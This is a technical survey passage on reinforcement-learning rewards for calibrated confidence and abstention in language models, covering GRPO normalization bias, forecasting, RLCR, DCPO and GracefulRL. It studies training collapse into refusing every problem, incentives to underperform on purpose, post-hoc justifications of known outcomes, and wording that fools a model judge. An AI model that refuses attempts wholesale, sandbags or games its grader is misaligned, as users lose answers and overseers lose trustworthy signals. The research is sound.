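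Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive a more general approximation. If $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those when it doesn't, the expected advantage is roughly

$$p\,\frac{S(q,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{S(q,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

When forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are about equal and the bias is negligible. As forecasts cluster above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Forecasts then rise further, which widens the gap between $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$. Subtracting the average is harmless by comparison, because in a group of $G$ responses it multiplies every expected advantage by $(G-1)/G$ and leaves their order unchanged.

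### Experiments with random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on artificial data. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories and gave each category a random probability of a "yes". A minimal model then learned to choose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, with the logarithmic rule as its reward. They compared GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation: GRPO with the division removed; PPO, which trains a second model to predict the expected reward and subtracts that prediction; and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group.

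They then trained Qwen3-4B on the results of a real experiment in which researchers turned down individual genes in human cells. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
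| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, GRPO's forecasts ended up at 0.99 for every category with a probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The probabilities above one half should average about 0.75, so these forecasts would produce an ECE of 0.24. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. It was nearly the same for all four algorithms, because a yes-or-no prediction depends only on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls.

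The gene results somewhat overstate the practical damage because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late version of the GRPO model to see where its forecasts would settle, even though its reward on validation data had begun to fall early in training. They trained only with the logarithmic rule, but they also calculated the advantages for the Brier rule and found the same pattern of bias.

Dividing by the standard deviation should do less harm in ordinary question answering. A question usually gets both right and wrong responses, so the same standard deviation rescales them all. The exception is a question that the model always answers the same way, because its responses are then all right or all wrong, just as all the rain forecasts share one outcome.

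### Forecasting events that happen once

Removing the division still leaves the noise that comes from each question having a single outcome. If an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model states 0.6, the Brier reward's derivative with respect to the forecast is 0.8 when the event happens and −1.2 when it doesn't. The average is 0.2, which correctly pushes the forecast up, but the standard deviation is 0.92. It takes about 21 such questions to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.2. Sampling more responses to each question doesn't reduce this noise, because they all share the same outcome.

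Training still works with enough questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions, each with news articles from before the prediction date. Its version of GRPO omits the division. Its best forecaster was trained with ReMax, which subtracts the reward of the model's most likely response, and with safeguards to keep training stable. Averaging seven training runs gave a mean Brier score of 0.190, while always stating 0.5 would give 0.25. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) similarly trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with proper scoring rules, applied to its forecasts once the events had resolved.

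*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared scoring rules by testing the trained models on 965 held-out questions. Every trained model had a lower Brier score and ECE than the untrained model. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUROC, and the model trained with the logarithmic rule had the lowest ECE. The models also generated different amounts of text during training, so the rule may not explain all of the difference between them. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a forecasting agent on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It used the Brier rule partly because the rule's limited range keeps the updates from varying too much.

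Many passes through the training data can also push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), which suggests stopping early. A proper rule can't prevent this, because once a model has memorized how a training question turned out, stating 0 or 100 percent earns the most reward on that question.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that rewarding single outcomes failed for a model that estimated each team's chance of winning during American football games. They blame the noise in single outcomes and the damage the updates did to the model's written reasoning. If a model reasons badly but happens to forecast the right winner, the update makes every step of that reasoning more probable. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and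 Prediction* (2026) describes a similar danger, that models will learn to write justifications for the known outcome instead of judgments the evidence supported at the time.

Singh and colleagues replaced the single outcome with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also avoided applying updates to the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning or by applying the updates only to the forecast. A seven-billion-parameter model that forecast directly became as well calibrated as the betting market. An unnamed frontier model and a simple table of past results reached the same Brier score, so the experiment is better evidence of how to avoid damage than of what a language model adds.

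The empirical rate is much less noisy. With 100 independent past games at a true rate of 0.7, its standard deviation is about 0.05, compared with 0.46 for a single outcome. But the rule is then proper only for the probability given the information used to group the games. If teams in a similar position have won 70 percent of the time, and the model knows of an injury that lowers the chance to 55 percent, stating 0.7 still earns the most reward. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information that neither their model nor the table had.

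### Learning to answer and to state confidence in one update

Singh and colleagues did not apply the updates to the reasoning because the outcomes were random. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) separate reasoning from confidence for mathematics and programming, where they argue that one update can't easily improve both the answer and the confidence.

Their proof compares two directions in which training could change the model, one that raises accuracy and one that lowers a calibration loss $\ell$. The degree to which the directions agree is

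$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,q),$$

where $c$ is the model's average confidence, and $a$ and $q$ are again a response's correctness and stated confidence. In an overconfident model, raising $c$ increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If right answers also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the directions conflict. Put simply, the model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer of its confident responses, and those are the responses most likely to be right.

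The proof by Ma and colleagues doesn't quite describe RLCR, because it compares average confidence with average accuracy and holds the accuracy target fixed, whereas RLCR scores each answer against its own outcome. At the same stated confidence $q$, RLCR's reward is $2q$ higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9 the difference is 1.8, compared with 1 for the binary reward, so the calibration term strengthens the incentive to be right. At 0.2 the difference is only 0.4, and variation in stated confidence accounts for more of the reward. If this weakens learning, accuracy should suffer most on hard problems.

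The measurements fit that prediction. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and compared RLCR with their own method, DCPO:

| Method | Accuracy, MATH-500 | ECE, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, written confidence | 88.0% | 0.105 | 40.0% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 0.051 | 32.8% | 0.224 |
| DCPO | 90.2% | 0.049 | 41.6% | 0.188 |

The AIME competition has only 30 problems a year, so RLCR's loss there amounts to about two problems. Over five mathematics tests, RLCR averaged 56.5 percent accuracy and DCPO 60.8 percent. The binary-reward model scored 60.4 percent with its usual prompt but 57.4 percent when the prompt also asked for a confidence, so the prompt may explain much of the accuracy apparently lost to calibration. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, accuracy was 32.0 percent with the binary reward, 26.7 percent with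 RLCR and 31.4 percent with DCPO.

DCPO gives each response two rewards, one for correctness and one for confidence. The advantage computed from the first applies only to the reasoning and answer, and the advantage from the second applies only to the stated confidence. The confidence target is the average of the response's own correctness and the fraction of its group that was correct. Recombining the two updates lowered average accuracy from 60.8 to 57.3 percent and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258, which is the most direct evidence for separating them. The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence.

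DCPO's confidence reward is not proper. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to accurate confidence under a strictly proper rule, but their reward penalizes the absolute difference between the confidence and a target. Half of that target comes from the average accuracy of the group of responses to the same question. Suppose 70 percent of the responses are right and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so the model's best report is 0.85. Squared error would make the best report 0.7, but the model would still understate differences between responses. If it knew that one response had a 90 percent chance of being right, its best report would be 0.8.

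Dropping the group's average from the target and using squared error would make the confidence reward strictly proper. *Rewarding Doubt* already achieves separation by treating the answer as fixed, and its scoring rule is proper apart from the clipping. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a target based only on the response's own correctness raised ECE slightly, to 0.138, and lowered accuracy to 58.7 percent. Both versions used absolute error, so the tests don't show how a proper reward would perform.

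### Training the probability of the chosen option

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the signals for questions with a fixed list of options, using the probability of the final option token as the confidence. When they sampled 64 responses per question from untrained Qwen3 models, that probability was above 0.99 in 95 to nearly 100 percent of cases, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no low-confidence responses to reinforce.

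To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched its answer at least 92 percent of the time and was still almost certain. The token probability seems to measure how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not whether the reasoning is right.

Yaldiz and colleagues therefore apply GRPO to the reasoning and train the option token directly. The token's target gives the chosen option a probability of 1 if it is right, and gives every option equal probability if it is wrong. For Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, this lowered ECE from 0.148 with GRPO alone to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 83.8 to 82.4 percent. On OpenBookQA, which the model hadn't been trained on, ECE fell from 0.049 to 0.018 and accuracy rose by about one point. Plain supervised training, which uses the proper logarithmic rule, had lower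 ECE on CommonsenseQA (0.060) but also lower accuracy (81.3 percent).

This method isn't proper either. With $K$ options and a success probability of $p$, the average target for the chosen option is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

With two options and $p = 0.7$, the model should state 0.85. A user who knows $K$ can recover $p$ from this number, so the distortion does little harm if someone corrects for it.

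Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, a company's technical report, describe a policy update that keeps the Brier incentive. Let $q_k$ be the model's probability for option $k$ and $p_k$ the true probability. The model samples one option and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability that it gave to that option. Training treats this reward as a fixed number. The model samples option $k$ with probability $q_k$, and $q_k \nabla \ln q_k = \nabla q_k$, so the expected update is

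$$\sum_k q_k\,(p_k-q_k)\,\nabla \ln q_k = \sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,\nabla q_k = -\tfrac12\,\nabla \sum_k (q_k-p_k)^2.$$

This is half the gradient of the Brier reward, and the update is zero when every $q_k$ equals $p_k$. Without the subtraction, the sum would be $\sum_k p_k \nabla q_k$, which pushes all the probability onto the most likely option. Ding and colleagues note that dividing by the group's standard deviation also pushes the top option's probability toward 1.

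The reward must stay fixed during the update. If the software also differentiates the subtracted $q_k$, training maximizes $\sum_k q_k(p_k-q_k)$ instead. With two options, if one has a true probability of 0.7, this sum is largest when the model gives that option a probability of 0.6.

Sampling an option is useful only if the feedback shows just whether that option was right. When the outcome is known, Ding and colleagues and *Narrow Decision Models* both recommend training directly on a proper scoring rule, which avoids the noise from sampling. The choice of rule still affects how fast errors disappear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that confident predictions receive smaller updates when a model computes its probability with a sigmoid, the usual function for turning an unbounded score into a probability. The paper describes this as a pull toward moderate probabilities,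 but under the Brier rule the smaller updates also slow the correction of confident mistakes. At a stated probability of 0.99, the Brier update is about one fiftieth the size of the logarithmic one.

### Checks for a training run

A developer can test the normalization by running the actual training code on artificial questions with known probabilities, as Bereket and Leskovec did. The trained model should output those probabilities. If it outputs 0.01 or 0.99 for nearly every category, the developer should first remove any division by the group's standard deviation.

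"Clipping" can mean two different operations. The first, used in PPO and GRPO, limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Bereket and Leskovec tried a loose limit and a very tight one, and neither affected calibration. The second limits the confidence itself, which can change which report earns the highest expected reward. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to rate answers from 0 to 10 and rescales the ratings to between 0.1 and 0.9 before applying the logarithmic rule. An answer with a success probability of 0.7 should then receive a rating of 7.5, and every answer above 0.9 should receive a 10. Users need to convert the ratings back before treating them as probabilities.

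Checker errors change what the model learns to predict. If a checker rejects a share $\beta$ of right answers and accepts a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, the best stated confidence under a proper rule is

$$p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

With $p = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the model should state 0.575. A checker's error rates can be high. For general questions, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports an AUROC against human judgments of 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. A developer can correct for constant error rates by checking a sample of answers by hand. This is harder if the errors depend on how the model writes, because training will favor whatever wording the checker wrongly accepts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites work in which a single token was enough to fool a model judge.

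Finally, the sampled confidences must differ. If every response to a question states 0.95, comparing responses can't show the model that 0.6 would have been better. A developer can measure this spread before training and, if it is close to zero, train the confidence directly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) does this by reading the confidence from a differentiable output instead of sampled text. A very small spread is also risky if the division remains in place, because in a group of wrong answers, confidences of 0.95 and 0.96 then produce advantages as large as 0.2 and 0.9 would.

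## Rewards that let the model abstain

A model can state its confidence and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer, or it can abstain and output "I don't know" when its confidence is too low. The binary reward discourages abstaining because even a wild guess gets a higher reward on average.

### The three-way reward

The usual remedy scores three outcomes instead of two. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the success probability is $p$, answering earns on average

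$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The expected reward under that policy, or value curve, is

$$V(p) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p-t}{1-t}\right).$$

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer receives a reward of −3. An answer with a success probability of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.6. At a success probability of 0.6, the expected reward is −0.6, so the model should abstain. The best achievable expected reward is 0 for success probabilities up to 0.75, then rises linearly to 1 at a success probability of 1.

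Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a penalty for errors is equivalent to a credit for abstaining. They prefer the credit because it is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75 percent of the marks, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses another version that keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

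| Version | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | With $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | $-t/(1-t)$ | 1, 0, −3 |
| Abstention credit | 1 | $t$ | 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Bounded | 1 | $2t-1$ | −1 | 1, 0.5, −1 |

For any one threshold $t$, the versions differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier, so they reward the same behavior. They are not interchangeable when a developer averages over many thresholds, because the multiplier depends on $t$.

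### Why accuracy-only grading pays for guessing

Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why language models still make up facts. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has barely seen them can't work them out. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model will invent at least about 20 percent of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

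Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But most popular benchmarks count "I don't know" as wrong, and developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

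Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. If abstaining earns credit $t$, withdrawing a set of answers raises the score only if the fraction that were correct is less than $t$. Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining ($t = 0$), so the safeguard can never raise it.

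They propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. A model can then guess when errors are not penalized and abstain when they are. They report that GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini under open rubrics, and that these rubrics favor adopting the safeguard.

The main objection is that a benchmark doesn't train a model. Developers can reward honesty in training whatever the leaderboards measure, and GPT-5-mini is some evidence that they already do. In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) accepts that training for honesty has narrowed the gap and calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. Kalai and colleagues answer that a safeguard is harder to adopt if it lowers the headline score, however well it works. The two positions are compatible, except where a benchmark is also used as training data. Ravikumar's example is GSM8K, a collection of school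 mathematics problems, where the benchmark's grade is also the training reward.

The argument also doesn't determine which confidence threshold to use. A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones sets it at 0.5. Ravikumar cites an index of this kind by Jackson and colleagues, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero by giving more right answers than wrong ones. Even a threshold of 0.5 is far too low for a question about an elevator's load limit.

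### From many thresholds to one scoring rule

Wu and colleagues let each user have their own threshold instead of choosing a single one. Their model always answers and states a confidence $q$. Software then shows a user with threshold $t$ the answer if $q$ is at least $t$, and "I don't know" otherwise. The training reward is the average reward the response would earn across all these users.

Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the bounded version, each user who sees the answer contributes $2a-1$, which is 1 or −1. Each user who sees "I don't know" contributes $2t-1$. The average is

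$$\int_0^q (2a-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = (2a-1)q + q - q^2 = a-(q-a)^2.$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward.

The resulting rule is proper because reporting any $q \neq p$ misleads users whose thresholds lie between $q$ and $p$ and helps no other users. It is proper however the developer weights the thresholds, and strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight.

Failing on purpose doesn't raise the expected reward either, because each user's value curve stays level or rises as $p$ rises, and so does the average of these curves. For RLCR the average is $p^2$. Tan and colleagues prove the same for averages of the error-penalty version. They also prove the converse: every proper rule whose expected reward for truthful reports never falls as $p$ rises is such an average plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the constant for right answers at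 least as large. The binary reward is the case in which every threshold has zero weight and the constant for right answers is 1.

### Whose risk tolerance counts

Putting more weight on the extremes gives a reward close to the logarithmic rule. Wu and colleagues weight each threshold in proportion to $1/(t(1-t))$ and leave out thresholds within a small distance $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1. Apart from a tiny constant, the average works out to

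$$a + \frac{1}{\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}\bigl[\,a\ln q + (1-a)\ln(1-q)\,\bigr],$$

with $q$ clipped to the same range. This is a correctness bonus plus a scaled-down logarithmic score. It also explains a result from Tan and colleagues' experiments, in which a full-weight logarithmic score ruined accuracy on hard questions and a weight of about 0.19 did not. That weight is $1/\ln 202$, which the formula gives when $\epsilon$ is 1/203. With the matching clipping, their reduced reward is an average of threshold rewards, so it gives no incentive to fail on purpose.

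The phrase "spread evenly" is ambiguous until the developer fixes the scaling. In the bounded version, a right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one for every user. In the error-penalty version, the difference is $1/(1-t)$, which is 2 for a user with a threshold of 0.5 and 100 for a user with a threshold of 0.99. An even average of error-penalty rewards therefore favors cautious users heavily. It gives the cautious Brier-log hybrid:

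| Reward | Weight on threshold $t$, bounded version | Weight on threshold $t$, error-penalty version |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | even | proportional to $1-t$ |
| Brier-log hybrid | proportional to $1/(1-t)$ | even |
| Scaled-down logarithmic | proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$ | proportional to $1/t$ |

Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing whose risk tolerance counts most. In the bounded version, RLCR puts 10 percent of its weight on users with thresholds above 0.9. The scaled-down logarithmic reward with $\epsilon = 0.01$ puts 26 percent on those users and another 26 percent on users with thresholds below 0.1, who want nearly every guess.

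A company whose customers all demand at least 90 percent reliability could put all the weight above 0.9. The model would then get the same reward for stating 0.2 as for stating 0.6, because no customer would see either answer. It would also get no extra reward for raising its probability of success from 0.2 to 0.6.

### Naming the threshold or stating a confidence

Before settling on stated confidence, Wu and colleagues tried the more direct method of telling the model the threshold $t$. They drew $t$ at random for each training problem, wrote the penalty into the prompt and applied the error-penalty reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems.

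The model didn't learn to use the threshold in the prompt. On the 2024 AIME problems, it abstained about equally often at every threshold. It abstained too much even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers aren't penalized, and still gave some wrong answers at $t = 1$. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from sampling thresholds.

The scaling may have made this worse. With thresholds drawn uniformly, one prompt in ten carries a penalty above 9 and one in a hundred a penalty above 99. The average penalty is infinite, so a model that hasn't learned to adjust to the threshold does best by refusing everything. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would soften this effect, if Wu and colleagues left it on. They reported results for only the first 60 training steps, so a longer run might also have done better.

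Stated confidence worked much better. Wu and colleagues trained one version with the RLCR reward and another with the scaled-down logarithmic reward. They also tried a method that needs no stated confidence and relies on the critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward from the text so far. When the reward is 1 or 0, the critic's prediction at the end of the response is an estimate of the success probability. In these results, the calibration error is a version of ECE that smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins:

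| Method | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59.0% | 0.79 | 0.33 | 46.6% | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Binary reward | 70.5% | 0.88 | 0.22 | 60.8% | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| RLCR reward | 75.5% | 0.96 | 0.03 | 62.1% | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Scaled-down logarithmic reward | 70.1% | 0.89 | 0.08 | 63.8% | 0.90 | 0.08 |
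| Binary reward, critic's prediction | 70.2% | 0.91 | 0.07 | 62.7% | 0.94 | 0.04 |

None of the calibrated versions lost a meaningful amount of accuracy, although the exams are small. The critic did nearly as well as RLCR without writing any extra text. The two confidence rewards are harder to compare, because Wu and colleagues used PPO for RLCR but GRPO for the logarithmic reward, which trained more stably with GRPO.

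### The comparison with larger models

Wu and colleagues claim that their small model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence of much larger models does. They tested this on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and asked the larger models for a confidence without training them to give one. Their main measure, the gain in signal-to-noise ratio, compares the ratio of right to wrong answers that users see, averaged over all confidence thresholds, with the same ratio when the model answers everything.

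This measure has a simpler form. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.4 reaches the 40 percent of users whose thresholds are lowest. The number of right answers that users see is therefore proportional to the average confidence of right answers, and the same is true of wrong answers, so the gain equals

$$\ln\frac{\text{average confidence when right}}{\text{average confidence when wrong}}.$$

The last column below gives accuracy minus the mean Brier score. This is the average RLCR reward, and so also the average bounded reward over users with evenly spread thresholds:

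| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Gain | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Small model, binary reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.10 | −0.16 |
| Small model, RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Small model, scaled-down logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
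| Small model, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.25 |

The trained small model separates its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5 does on these problems. But this gain overstates the model's lead and doesn't measure calibration, since halving every stated confidence would leave the gain unchanged.

The gain also tends to favor weaker models, although Wu and colleagues describe it as insensitive to accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model with a 20 percent chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 60 percent chance on the rest has a gain of 0.41. A second calibrated model, with chances of 80 and 40 percent, has the same AUROC but a gain of only 0.29. For a user whose threshold is chosen at random, GPT-5 is worth about twice as much as the small model, because it gets far more problems right. All the larger models here date from 2025, so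 the results don't show how current models would compare.

The training carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, the RLCR-trained model's AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the untrained model, and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe this error as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45) and Grok 4 (0.31). But the small model answered only 6 percent of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it was still far too confident. Its average reward was −0.28, while always stating a confidence of zero would have earned 0. The critic's predictions were even less calibrated, with an error of 0.67.

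Wu and colleagues extended the method to individual steps of a solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones instead of hiding the whole answer. The model states a confidence for each step, and a formula combines these into one number for the reward, which still depends only on the final answer. Multiplying the confidences can hide overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80 percent multiply to 11 percent, which may be about right for the answer even though every step looks fairly safe. If the formula takes the lowest confidence instead, the model has to mark at least one step as very doubtful to reach a number that low. With GPT-5 judging each step, the AUROC was 0.79 for the lowest-confidence formula, 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 for the untrained model. The critic did not work for individual steps, because its prediction fell where the model pointed out a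 contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

### When training collapses into refusal

Other groups, including Wei and colleagues (*TruthRL*) and Mohamadi and colleagues (*Honesty over Accuracy*), have trained models directly on a three-way reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* calls this approach reinforced hesitation. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail badly. That paper uses the abstention-credit version, with a credit $c$ that plays the same role as the threshold $t$.

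Suppose a model starts out solving 20 percent of problems and the credit for abstaining is 0.4. Abstaining then earns twice as much on average as trying, so training makes abstention more common. The model might have reached 60 percent with practice, but it soon stops attempting problems. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the update is zero. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient of the expected reward shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the other outcomes.

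They first tested this with a small network that moves through a maze and can either reach the goal or retreat to a safe square that is easy to reach. With a credit of 0.4, the network soon retreated every time, whether trained with GRPO or RLOO. With RLOO, it stopped retreating at a credit of 0.1 and always retreated at every credit they tried from 0.3 up. Only a credit of 0.2, close to the network's initial success rate, preserved some of both behaviors. Qwen3-1.7B, a language model trained on DAPO-Math-17k with RLOO and a credit of 0.4, likewise ended up abstaining on every training problem.

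Setting the credit just below the model's current success rate did not reliably solve the problem. With a four-billion-parameter model, abstentions rose to about 30 percent and then vanished around step 850.

Arora and colleagues' remedy, GracefulRL, changes the quantity that training maximizes. If $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities that a response to a given question is a success or an error, it maximizes

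$$(1-c)\ln p_S + c\ln(1-p_E).$$

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more, so one lucky success can move the model away from constant abstention. In a group with one right answer, 20 abstentions and 11 errors, and with $c = 0.4$, the right answer counts 2.5 times as much as an abstention under the expected-reward method. It counts 17.5 times as much under GracefulRL with the smoothing that Arora and colleagues used.

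The remedy also changes when the model should abstain. Suppose the model has a success probability of $p$ on a question and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Maximizing the expected reward means never answering when $p$ is below $c$. Setting the derivative of the GracefulRL objective to zero shows that the model should instead answer a share

$$\frac{1-c}{1-p}$$

of the time when $p$ is below $c$, and always answer when $p$ is above it. With $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.1$, the model should still answer 22 percent of the time. GracefulRL keeps the model practicing on hard questions by accepting some answers that the stated credit would rule out.

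### Results of GracefulRL

Arora and colleagues trained one model for five levels of caution. Each prompt ended with a sentence such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", and the credit for abstaining rose with the level of caution, from 0 to 0.8. On AIME problems, moving from the boldest setting to the most cautious one cut a four-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and lowered its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Only about 4 percent of the answers it no longer gave would have been right.

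The model still answered more often than a threshold of 0.8 allows. Its success rate at the most cautious setting was at most 17.8 percent, so at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right, which is consistent with the calculation above.

These results also weaken the case against stating the desired caution in the prompt. Wu and colleagues' model did not respond to the threshold, but Arora and colleagues' model did. The two experiments differed in training objective, penalty size, training length and whether they used numbers or words, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. The caution also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions, the model's abstention score (an F1 score, which balances missed abstentions against needless ones) rose from 0.47 at a credit of 0.2 to 0.68 at a credit of 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct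 scored 0.59.

Arora and colleagues also trained models with RLCR and made them abstain when their confidence fell below a chosen threshold. At the same error rate, models trained with GracefulRL gave more correct answers than the RLCR models at both model sizes. But GracefulRL also gives rare successes extra weight, while RLCR used ordinary RLOO, so this result doesn't show that training on abstention beats training on confidence. A fairer test would give RLCR the same kind of objective, and Arora and colleagues leave that test for future work.

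### Whether paid abstention discourages effort on hard questions

A common charge against these rewards is that they teach a model to give up. The value curves show how far the incentive itself supports this. Each row gives the increase in expected reward when the success probability rises by 0.2:

| Rise in success probability | Binary reward | Abstention credit, $t = 0.75$ | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
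| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

With a single threshold of 0.75, the model gains nothing from getting better at a question until its accuracy on that question passes 75 percent. Accuracy on a hard problem usually has to rise from 10 to 30 to 50 percent first, so the criticism is fair for a high threshold applied from the start of training. Arora and colleagues' collapsed runs are the clearest evidence for this criticism.

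RLCR always rewards improvement, but only very slightly on the hardest questions. This may be why, when Arora and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model with RLCR, its accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell, while its Brier score generally kept improving. They also report that in one run on DAPO-Math-17k, a model trained with RLCR ended up using only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, though this didn't happen with the four-billion-parameter model. Such a collapse would reinforce itself, because RLCR rewards a right answer little more than a wrong one when confidence is that low, and no more at a confidence of 0.

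Wu and colleagues used the same reward and nearly the same training data but saw no loss of accuracy. Their model was much stronger before training, when it solved 59 percent of the 2024 AIME problems. RLCR gives a stronger incentive to improve than the binary reward does whenever the success probability is above 0.5. Together, the two results suggest that RLCR is riskier for a model that starts out failing most of its training problems.

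Rewarding abstention can even increase success when a mistake ends the task. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which one wrong move loses the game, and counted an unfinished board with no explosion as an abstention. With no credit for abstaining, the model cleared 67.4 percent of boards and hit a mine on 17.0 percent. When trained with GracefulRL and a credit of 0.5, it cleared 77.4 percent and hit a mine on 6.0 percent. When trained with ordinary RLOO and the same credit, it never cleared a board. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win, an advantage that doesn't exist for a single question with a single answer.

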